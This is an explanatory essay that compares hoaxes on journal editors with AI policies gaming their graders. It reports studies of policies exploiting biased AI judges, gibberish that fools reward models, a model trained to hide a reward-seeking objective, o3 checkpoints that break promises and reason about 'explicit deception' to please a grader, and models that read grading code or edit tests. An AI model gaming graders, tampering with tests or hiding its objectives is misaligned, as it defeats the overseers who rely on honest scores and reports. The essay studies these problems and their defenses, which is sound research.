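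The policy almost never produced such bait by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first trained it on examples that contained some. Without this step, it did not exploit a judge within 300 training steps. The formula therefore predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first if it exploits any. A judge's flaws may go unexploited because the policy rarely produces answers that trigger them.

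With more time or a different policy, training can still accidentally produce a policy that exploits the judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes 16 training runs, one of which went wrong. The policy in that run, also Qwen3-4B, changed little for about 400 steps. Within a few hundred more, the share of its answers that the judge marked correct on a factual quiz jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The policy had not been trained on the quiz, so it had found a way to get answers past the judge rather than learned the correct ones.

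A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how easily it can be exploited. Lyu and colleagues compared an open model with a version that other researchers had trained further to check answers. The specialized version was more accurate (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. The policy exploited the specialized version in all three runs on hard problems and the original in one run.

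### Judges that nobody had tampered with

The same divergence occurs when the judge has only its original weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, as the judge, and repeated the training with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

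With the weak judge, the share of newly earned rubric points that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, according to the panel, the policy didn't deserve most of the new credit it was getting. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

On HealthBench, which the researchers used as an outside check, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, although the judge's scores had kept rising. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern in a setting much further from current practice.

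The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Sometimes a rubric point had several parts and the judge gave credit to an answer that met only some of them, such as one that named a drug but not its dose when both were required. Sometimes the judge credited a claim that the answer had only implied. And sometimes it accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

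These biases are mostly failures to check, so "tastes" is a slightly loose word for them. A policy can still learn to exploit them by touching on many topics without getting any of them quite right.

A better judge could not make up for what the rubric left out. Strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's when they judged without one. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics mostly rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The raters who pressed ChatGPT's thumbs-up button likewise gave honest ratings, but those ratings did not cover everything that matters in an answer.

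### The bonus jokes

A rubric is harder to write when the task is to be funny. The forum post *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1* describes an informal experiment in which Qwen3-8B wrote jokes and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored them. At first GPT-4.1 rated only how funny each joke was, from 1 to 5, which led Qwen to repeat well-known jokes. The experimenters then gave GPT-4.1 a more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality.

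The scores rose as the jokes became absurd. Qwen often added "bonus jokes" at the end, and GPT-4.1 rewarded them generously. In one case, a tiny alien spaceship in the bonus joke apparently helped earn 6 out of 10 for humor and 7 for originality. The post's author disagreed with both scores.

The experimenters thought they had given originality too much weight, so they went back to a single humor score and told the judge to consider originality within it. Scores rose again, and two jokes tied for first with 9 out of 10. At least one involved a timeshare in hell. The author began to worry about how highly GPT-4.1 rated jokes about the devil scamming people, and restarted the training from an earlier point. The eventual winner was absurd in a vaguely profound way, although nobody had asked for that style.

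Nobody planted these preferences, and the experimenters learned about them by reading what Qwen wrote. The evidence is anecdotal, since no panel of people rated the jokes and readers might disagree with the author about what is funny. But one reader found a similar case after having another OpenAI model, o4-mini, write a joke about tracing the family history of a sourdough starter. The reader could not make sense of the joke, yet GPT-4o and Claude both rated it above the most popular joke on a Reddit forum.

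The judge's instructions can matter as much as the model. Another reader asked Claude about one of Qwen's jokes, and Claude gave it 6 out of 10 and a confused explanation of the humor. When the reader added that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty, Claude gave it 3 out of 10 and called it disjointed. Someone else who tried this got the same complaint but a score of 7, so Claude could evidently identify the fault without lowering the score for it.

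The bonus joke, the closing "feel free to ask", the self-congratulating postscript and the "What should I do?" on a Reddit summary all go at the end of an answer and leave the rest unchanged. A policy can add this kind of bait without giving up anything it already does well, so it may discover it more easily than bait that requires rewriting the whole answer.

### High scores for gibberish

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading reward models can score obvious gibberish higher than answers written by GPT-5. Random text scored very low, so in the terms used for Bohannon's journals, these reward models are biased rather than absent evaluators.

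Human editors also accept nonsense, but only if it looks meaningful, as the Ern Malley poems and Sokal's false physics did. Editors favor things like a fashionable style or a welcome conclusion, which they can find only in a text they can read, or at least think they can read.

A reward model can score a text without understanding it. Nearly all the answers it was trained on were readable, so its training doesn't ensure that every meaningless string gets a low score. It also returns a score for every input, whereas an editor who receives a page of gibberish can decline to judge it and ask the author what it is.

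Editors are also much harder to experiment on than reward models. Some meaningless text might conceivably please a particular editor, but almost all of it wouldn't, so a hoaxer would need an enormous number of verdicts to find the text that did. The grievance studies hoaxers made 48 submissions in ten months. An editor would stop reading an author's submissions after even a few pages of gibberish, while a reward model scores the ten-thousandth attempt as it would have scored the first.

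## Models that are told what their grader wants

The policies trained against biased AI judges learned by trial and error what each judge rewarded, whereas Sokal guessed what his editors would like before he sent them anything. A language model might also be able to guess in advance what its grader will reward, since its training data includes a lot about how companies train and test AI models.

Suppose two policies both end their medical answers with "feel free to ask". One does so out of habit, because answers with that ending scored well in training. The other does so because it has learned that its grader (an automated evaluator) rewards the phrase. Nobody could tell the two apart from their answers. But if both then read that the grader now penalizes the phrase, the second policy will drop it at once, while the first will keep using it until training has penalized it often enough.

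Researchers call the second behavior reward-seeking. Meinke (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. In a well-known experiment with a boat-racing game, the AI player went round in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. This was reward hacking, but the player had no concept of reward, so it could not have been seeking it. A model might also notice that it could cheat on a programming task by writing in the answers the tests expect, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and write an honest program instead. That model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, and it might cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

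### A model trained on invented tastes

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether a model would exploit reward-model biases it had learned about only from documents. The researchers invented 52 biases and trained a model on documents that presented them as real. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to responses with chocolate in recipes, country populations in parentheses, needless decimal places, movie recommendations or reminders to vote. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases but held a few back. The model also exploited the held-out biases, although training had never rewarded it for that.

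Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, got the same result with Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 46 of the tastes and held out five. For each question they generated several answers, counted how many relevant tastes each one satisfied, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. They discarded every example in which a held-out taste appeared or would have been relevant. The model still began to exploit the held-out tastes more often. When they trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers, it generalized less to the held-out tastes.

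Separate habits can't easily explain these results. Rewarding a model for adding decimal places shouldn't lead it to recommend movies unless it has learned that the two behaviors belong together, as this model had from the documents. But the documents may also have taught it what a typical AI assistant is like. When the researchers asked the model why it gave odds as well as percentages, it called this a common trait of AI models and attributed it to biases in reward models. Further training may then have encouraged it to play the typical assistant, including its quirks.

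One could distinguish between these explanations by telling the model that reward models no longer give movie recommendations higher scores. A model optimizing for a high score would stop making them, while one playing a character might continue.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable topics. One feature was active both when the model cited populations, added decimals, recommended movies or encouraged voting, and when it read the documents describing these tastes. This suggests that the model had connected them, but playing a character could produce the same connection. The feature also isn't a clear sign that the model is thinking about reward, because in the original Llama it was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry and machine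 learning.

### How the auditors found the objective

Marks and colleagues also gave the model to four teams, without telling them about its objective, to see whether they could discover it. Three teams found it after searching the training data, looking at the model's internal features and trying prompts that got around its training. The fourth team could only query the model, without seeing its weights or training data, and did not find it.

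Asking the model directly was not much use because the researchers had trained it to hide its objective. One of the invented biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect how AI models behave, so hiding the objective was itself a way to score well. In the replication, the model often revealed the objective before this last stage of training but almost never did afterwards, even when the AI model questioning it already knew what the objective was.

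An auditor can sometimes get around such training by having the model write the user's next message, or continue a text that discusses "the assistant" in the third person. With the original model, 1.2% of samples from the first method and 11.4% from the second revealed something about what reward models score highly. Both methods essentially failed with the replication.

Purpose-built models may also be easier to audit than ordinary ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject strongly biases its internal activity, and that researchers can use simple tools to work out the subject from these biases. A model that became reward-seeking over a long and varied training run might contain fewer clues.

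### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Marks and colleagues set out to make a reward-seeker, so their experiment can't show whether ordinary training produces one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for reward-seeking in a real training run. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

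For each test, the researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained them on opposite sets of fake documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. One copy might learn that OpenAI's grader rewards building lists in the programming language Python with list comprehensions while users prefer for-loops, and the other would learn the reverse. The researchers did the same with single and double quotation marks and with two ways of handling errors. They also tested cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU law.

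The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models responded, so a model could not learn the behavior by imitating AI models in them. Such imitation could explain the results of Marks and colleagues.

The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often a copy uses feature $f$ after learning that the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. The second is how often the other copy uses $f$ after learning the reverse. If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap is zero if the model ignores both parties' preferences, and negative if it follows the users' preferences over the grader's.

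The second party is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes may conclude that users like it too. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognize that as a test. In one example, a model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that. That choice would have counted as evidence against reward-seeking, even though the model was trying to please a grader.

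To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to how that version was trained, partly because the original model already favored the grader, but the method still got a known answer wrong.

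### How far o3 followed the grader

Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints, no matter which party the researchers set against the grader. The gaps changed comparatively little when the researchers set the other parties against one another. The gap in the grader's favor clearly grew on the short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some others, including a set of more realistic exercises.

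Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one copy's documents, the grader now rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a particular editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

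| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished made the late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise about 68 times higher, and the early checkpoint's about twice as high. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, beliefs about the grader again made a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

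The late checkpoint already broke the promise in close to 87% of cases before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished changed its behavior little. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it much more honest, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. A reward-seeker can therefore behave well if its grader rewards good behavior, but it may stop if it starts to believe the grader wants something else.

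The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained by rewarding them for writing programs that passed automated tests. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average gap for list comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A habit of editing tests would not by itself make a model respond more to the grader's preference for one kind of loop, so both models had probably learned something more general about graders.

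### Simpler explanations

Højmark and colleagues tested several alternative explanations for the increase and concluded that none adequately explained it. These included the possibility that later checkpoints reason for longer and so have more chances to recall the documents, and the possibility that the late checkpoint learned more from the documents. The comparisons between other parties don't by themselves rule out better learning. If o3 had always preferred the grader but had no preference between users and leadership, better learning would have widened only the gaps that involved the grader.

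In the honesty test, both early copies broke the promise much less often than the early checkpoint had before reading the documents, so they had clearly learned something from them. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. But which party wanted honesty affected the early copies much less than the late ones.

Alternatively, the model may treat the grader as an expert. One of the fake documents describes comprehensions as a sign of Python expertise and says that programs using them do very well on quality checks. A model aiming only to write good code might follow that advice, and successful training might make it trust the grader more. This could explain the results on programming style, but it is a poor explanation for breaking a promise. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken promise as a serious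 failure. It then reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, called its own plan "explicit deception" and carried it out. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

The results could also depend on the particular documents or on side effects of training on them. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the rates differed by only four to six points, but the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%. All the o3 results come from a single training run, and most come from short tasks.

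In a first attempt to find the effect elsewhere, the forum user vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It found no such increase. Olmo probably had much less of this training than o3. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model may just mean that the recipe needs adjusting. The warning is reasonable, but it makes their claim harder to refute.

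### What counts as representing a grader

For Højmark and colleagues, a model represents its grader if its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. Getting high scores isn't enough, and neither is mentioning graders, since a model can think about a grader and then ignore it. They admit the boundary isn't sharp. A model might have learned a crude rule to do whatever it has read that graders reward, without any detailed idea of what a grader is. But even this rule differs from an ordinary habit, because it lets the model respond to a preference that training has never rewarded.

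The o3 experiment tested only whether the model acts on such beliefs, because the researchers supplied them. A hoaxer also has to work out what the editor likes, and there is some evidence that models do this too. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts. Some checkpoints also searched for the grading program and read it, in up to a third of samples, which is more like finding the referee's notes than reading the journal. In one case, the model learned that the grader checked for a particular piece of code and added that code to a program that didn't need it. Early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had less information and speculated about what a hypothetical grader would probably check.

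Models don't always write such reasoning down. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When the company suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than monitoring alone because it shows the model was using the representation to get reward.

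### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

A trait can spread in training without the model having any beliefs about a grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to reproductive success. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers has some trait, such as a closing joke. For a trait that is either present or absent, the equation gives the change in that share as

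$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(w_1 - w_0)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $w_1$ is how strongly training reinforces answers with the trait, $w_0$ how strongly it reinforces the others, and $\bar{w}$ the average over all answers. If half the answers end with a joke, $w_1$ is 1.2 and $w_0$ is 0.8, the share rises from 50% to 60%. If only 2% do, it rises to about 3%. If none do, nothing happens.

In one of the paper's experiments, rewards depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers gave some actions a label that was only correlated with that quality. Labels became more common if they went with high reward and rarer if they went with low reward, closely following the equation. So reasoning about graders could become more common even if it didn't raise the score, as long as it tended to accompany high-scoring answers.

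*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a broader mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

An example with 10,000 practice attempts shows why. With 10 kinds of task, a model gets 1,000 attempts at each, which may be plenty for learning a separate trick for every kind. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10 attempts at each. But a model can practice predicting what the grader wants on all 10,000 attempts, however many kinds of task there are.

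*Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, explores this idea in a toy model where each attempt uses either reasoning about reward or a task-specific skill. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over. This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives the model an advantage on average, and that what the model learns this way carries over to new environments at least as well as task-specific skills do.

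Both assumptions could be wrong. One reader of the post pointed out that reward-seeking might depend on ordinary skill at each task. A model that can predict exactly what a grader of Python programs will reward still has to be able to write Python, and training might improve its Python instead of its reasoning about the grader. The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but do not test it, because the researchers did not have a less varied run to compare them with.

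Training on varied tasks should favor any strategy that works on many of them, including doing what the user asks. When the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, this strategy earns the same score as reward-seeking, and training can't distinguish between the two. Reward-seeking has an advantage only on tasks where the grader makes mistakes that a model can anticipate.

Even then, the model may not be seeking reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously several related motives that carry different risks. For example, a model that wanted its developer to release it might try just as hard to please the grader during training. The gap that Højmark and colleagues measure would be large for that model too, because it shows how much the grader's wishes influence a model, whatever the model's motive.

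## Defenses and how well they worked

An evaluator can often defend itself without knowing why a submission contains bait. The defense only has to make bait less rewarding than honest work, or easier to catch.

### Hiding the favored feature

Evaluators can't reward a feature they can't see, so blind review hides the author's name. This removed an advantage in Okike's study, where reviewers recommended acceptance less often when they couldn't see the two famous names. Hiding names can also protect unknown authors, since Vernon Smith's paper did better with no name than with his obscure coauthor's name.

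Blind review doesn't seem to make reviewers read more carefully. In Okike's experiment and in the 1998 trial at the *British Medical Journal*, reviewers found about the same number of planted errors whether or not they saw the authors' names.

Blind review might have kept *Social Text* from publishing Sokal's article. Ross wrote that the editors would have rejected it if a humanist had sent it, so on his account they should also have rejected it without a name, as long as the text didn't reveal the author's profession. Blind review would not have helped against the dog park paper, because nobody had heard of its author. Blind reviewers also can't use the author's name, which is sometimes a useful clue to quality, and they can't notice that an author doesn't exist, so someone else has to check.

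The result of a study is harder to hide, because reviewers normally see a paper after the study is over. Registered reports get around this by having authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. When the authors later submit the full paper, reviewers check that they followed the plan and that the conclusions follow from the results (*Decisions, decisions* describes both stages). According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now use it.

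Mahoney's experiment had already suggested that this might work. Referees who read the version without results recommended it about as favorably as others recommended the version with positive results.

### What registered reports can prove

The best-known evidence comes from Scheel and colleagues (2021). *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some registered reports are replications, and replications might fail more often, but the preprint notes that the figure was still 50% when direct replications were excluded.

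Such a gap could arise if journals reject negative results, if authors do not submit them, or if authors adjust an analysis until it gives a positive result. Registered reports should reduce all three. But researchers may also choose the format for ideas they are less sure of, which would produce a gap even if the format had no effect. The preprint states that the study did not directly test whether registered reports reduce bias.

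Reviewers' bias can probably explain only a little of the gap. Suppose 44 out of every 100 psychology studies support their first hypothesis, and reviewers recommend 97.3% of positive papers and 80.0% of negative ones, as they did in the orthopedic experiment. They would recommend about 43 positive and 45 negative papers, so 49% of the recommended papers would be positive. For that share to reach 96%, about 97% of the negative studies would have to go unpublished. Unless editors are far more biased than reviewers, most of the gap has to come from what authors do before they submit, or from differences in the hypotheses they test.

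Antidepressant trials show how much authors and journals together can distort the published evidence. Drug companies have to register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration, so researchers can count the ones that were never published. *Can you trust the published literature?* reports that about half of the trials had negative results. Nearly all the positive trials were published, compared with only half of the negative ones. Ten negative trials were published as positive because their authors left out or changed the main outcome.

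A public plan without a promise of publication seems to help less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 studies whose authors had posted their plans in advance with 193 similar studies without such plans. The studies with plans had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no lower. Two earlier comparisons had found a lower share, but both had included registered reports. The promise may matter more than the plan, since authors who are guaranteed publication have less reason to want a positive result.

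Parapsychology offers an unusual test because most scientists would agree on the right answer, which is that nobody has psychic abilities. *Registered reports*, an analysis of an early version of the format, covers 60 papers on alleged psychic abilities. In the ordinary papers, 28.4% of the statistical tests were significant, compared with 8.4% in the registered ones. If most scientists are right, about 5% of tests should still be significant by chance at the usual threshold. That figure is within the margin of error for the registered papers (4.0% to 16.8%) but well below the range for the ordinary papers.

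Later comparisons with better matching found a gap in the same direction, but it can be smaller. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) matched sport science papers by journal and year. Results supported the first hypothesis in 70% of registered reports and 86% of ordinary papers. This difference could be due to chance, because the study found only ten suitable registered reports. Across all hypotheses, the figures were 54% and 79%. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and also found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports, but O'Mahony wrote that establishing the cause needs further research.

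The registered report format doesn't seem to lower the quality of papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on 19 criteria. Ordinary papers did not score higher on any of them, including novelty and creativity. Authors do lose flexibility, because they have to wait for approval before collecting data and can then make only minor changes.

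Authors who register a plan don't always keep to it. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* reports a comparison of published papers with their registered plans, which matched on only 60% of the criteria on average. Clayson, one of the researchers, doesn't suspect fraud. He suspects that busy authors don't bother to report small changes, but said the approach was "not the panacea we were hoping it would be". Referees who don't compare the paper with the plan still have to trust the author.

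A registered report removes the advantage of inventing a welcome result, because the journal decides whether to publish the paper before seeing the results, though it can't stop a hoaxer from inventing data.

### Checking the source

Margaux Blanchard could explain almost anything by email, but she could not supply payment details or copies of her records requests. The writer who pitched *Undark* a story about Vietnam recruits failed a voice call. These checks work best when the submitter has to produce something an honest person already has, like a degree or knowledge of their own article.

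The evidence for these defenses consists of individual cases, mostly ones where they worked. No experiment seems to have measured how many impostors a phone call catches or how many honest newcomers it deters. A call takes an editor only a few minutes, but the time adds up when there are hundreds of pitches.

Identity checks also don't stop a real person from submitting a hoax article. Sokal would have passed any such check, and so would the retired professor who lent his name to the grievance studies hoaxers.

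Asking for raw data would have caught more of the hoaxes. For the dog park paper, the hoaxers would have had to invent notes on nearly 10,000 dogs, which would have taken far longer than writing a few paragraphs about fieldwork. But this check wouldn't work on papers that only make an argument, such as the one in *Hypatia*, because they have no data.

Some researchers have looked for easier ways to spot papers from suspect sources. *Fake publications in biomedical science* tested a rule based on authors' email addresses and hospital affiliations, and a broader one that adds up several indicators. The broader rule flagged 94% of known fakes and 11.5% of papers presumed genuine. If 50 of 1,000 submissions were fake, it would flag 47 of them and about 109 of the 950 genuine papers, so about 70% of the flagged papers would be genuine.

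An editor could use such a rule to decide whom to ask for more evidence, but not whom to reject. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology* found that the fake papers at one journal looked ordinary in most respects, and warned that using an author's country as a clue could discriminate against honest authors.

AI developers have less need to check who produced an answer, but people who compare models need to. LMArena did this when it added the public version of Llama 4 to its leaderboard.

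### Checking the substance

Sokal's scientist friends soon saw that something was wrong with his article. *Social Text* could easily have shown it to a physicist, and that check would have worked whatever the editors thought of the author or the conclusion. Specialist review can help even when the reviewers miss most of the errors. Emergency medicine reviewers missed most of the major errors in a fake migraine trial, but very few recommended acceptance.

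But specialists are scarce, and they have their own preferences. The referees for *Fat Studies* were specialists in fat studies, and the journal still accepted a hoax paper. For a paper that crosses disciplines, an editor should probably choose a reader from the discipline whose authority the paper relies on, which in Sokal's case was physics.

AI models can now do some of this reading. In *Use of large language models to identify pseudo‐information*, researchers gave a parody of a scientific paper to several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far behind current ones. Claude recognized the parody, picked out the meaningless terms and identified a phrase borrowed from *Hamlet*. This was an easy test, because the parody was written to be recognized and contained cartoon characters. The policies that learned to get good ratings from AI judges show that a model can evaluate text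 poorly once someone is optimizing against it.

In training, a developer can sometimes replace the human reader with a program that verifies answers. The program may run tests on the policy's code or check its final answer to a math problem against the known solution. Flattery and a confident tone then don't increase the reward. Wen and colleagues found that models trained directly on correctness misled human raters far less often than models trained on approval.

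Wang and colleagues point out that such rewards are narrow. A checker that grades only the final answer gives the same score to a valid proof and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Policies can also learn to tamper with the tests, as the models trained by Redwood Research did. The larger problem is that most of what people want from a chatbot, such as wise advice about a quarrel, has no answer key for a program to check against.

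### Screening for known patterns

In 2005, graduate students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that generates nonsense computer science papers by filling a fixed set of sentence patterns with technical terms. Other people used it and similar programs to add real publications to their records. In 2021 IOP Publishing began retracting five such papers, including "Decoupling Evolutionary Programming from Gigabit Switches in Neural Networks", according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence* (2021). An outside whistleblower had spotted the papers after the publisher missed them.

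Software can easily find SCIgen papers because they follow fixed patterns. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (2021) reports finding 243 of them from 19 publishers. About one in six of the papers the detector flagged was a false alarm (83.6% precision), so a person had to check each flagged paper. The researchers estimated that SCIgen papers make up 75 of every million papers in computing and information science.

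Most of the papers remained available after they were found. Publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34, but they still offered the other 197 without any warning and sometimes charged for them.

Any computer scientist who read a page of a SCIgen paper would notice that it made no sense, so a publisher that needs a SCIgen detector isn't having its submissions read properly. In the terms used for Bohannon's journals, these evaluators were absent. A detector blocks papers from one program but doesn't make anyone read the submissions. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* notes that IEEE and Springer removed more than 120 computer-generated papers in 2014, seven years before IOP's retractions.

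Detectors now look for other patterns too. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac developed the Problematic Paper Screener, which checks 130 million papers every week for nine kinds of clue (Cabanac, in *Fake papers are contaminating the world’s scientific literature*). One is the "tortured phrase", an awkward expression that software produces when it replaces standard scientific terms with synonyms. The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* reports nearly 19,000 papers with at least five such phrases each, compared with just over 280 written entirely by SCIgen. The screener has contributed to more than 1,000 retractions, and some publishers now use it to check submissions before publication.

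Newer fakes are harder to classify. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* describes a model that flags papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those of retracted papers from paper mills, companies that sell fake research. In the most-cited tenth of cancer journals, it flagged 3,383 of 28,991 papers from 2022, or nearly 12%. Resembling a retracted paper is much weaker evidence of fakery than containing a SCIgen sentence, so some of the flagged papers are surely genuine.

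Chatbots have added another pattern, references to papers that don't exist. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report a *Nature* analysis suggesting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid references generated by AI. Cabanac found that a dental journal had cited a paper attributed to him that he did not recognize. Editors can check whether references exist without disadvantaging honest authors. But this check would not have caught the papers by Sokal and the grievance studies hoaxers, because all their citations were real.

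### Raising entry standards

The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) lists journals that meet certain standards, and many authors and libraries rely on it. In Bohannon's sting, 45% of the listed publishers that reached a decision accepted his fake paper. The directory then made every journal reapply under stricter rules.

Frantsvåg (2019), in *The DOAJ Spring Cleaning 2016 and What Was Removed*, points out that the directory's parent company announced this reform in December 2012, ten months before Bohannon's article, though the sting probably made it more urgent. The new criteria took effect in March 2014, and on 9 May 2016 the directory removed the journals that had missed the deadline.

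DOAJ (2016) announced that it would remove about 3,300 journals. Frantsvåg compared the list before and after and counted 2,859 removals, or 24.6% of the 11,644 journals listed. The directory removed these journals because they had not reapplied, without examining them.

Publishers with a single journal lost nearly a third of their titles, while those with more than 50 lost almost none. The directory suspected that it had outdated email addresses for many small publishers, so some may not have known about the deadline. Frantsvåg found no sign that the lost journals published worse research, although he studied only technical matters such as licenses. The deadline therefore mostly tested whether a publisher was organized enough to fill in a form, and a journal that depends on author fees has a strong incentive to do that.

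The applications that the directory did read are more informative. It had rejected 2,058 of them by the end of the process in December 2017. It did not give reasons, but Frantsvåg suspects that poor editorial quality was an important one.

*Improvement of Editorial Quality of Journals Indexed in DOAJ* (Marchitelli, Galimberti and colleagues, 2017) covers all removals from the directory between its launch in 2003 and May 2016. Its abstract, reproduced in *New Article* (Price, 2017), reports 3,776 removals, only 375 of them for ethical issues. Only 158 of the removed journals were on the librarian Jeffrey Beall's lists of suspect publishers. The researchers concluded that the directory's quality had noticeably improved, but one of them worked for the directory. Finding out whether the 45% acceptance rate has fallen would require sending the listed journals another fake paper.

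### Defenses inside AI training

The most common defense in RLHF is the penalty for drifting from the original model. It changes what the policy is trying to maximize to

$$r - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best policy under this rule takes the starting probability of each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

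Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain bait that raises the score by one point, and the answers are otherwise equally good. With a penalty of $\beta = 1$, the share rises to 2.7%. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.25$, it rises to 36%. A real improvement worth one point would spread at the same rate, because the penalty slows down everything the policy could learn. This is a bit like an editor keeping out hoaxes by accepting fewer papers of every kind.

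An ensemble replaces the reward model with several separately trained ones and averages their scores. If one of five models overrates an output by 5 points and the others score it correctly, the average is only 1 point too high, but if all five learned the same bias from the same human comparisons, the average is still 5 points too high. Similarly, four positive readings at *Social Text* were no better than one because the readers shared the same bias.

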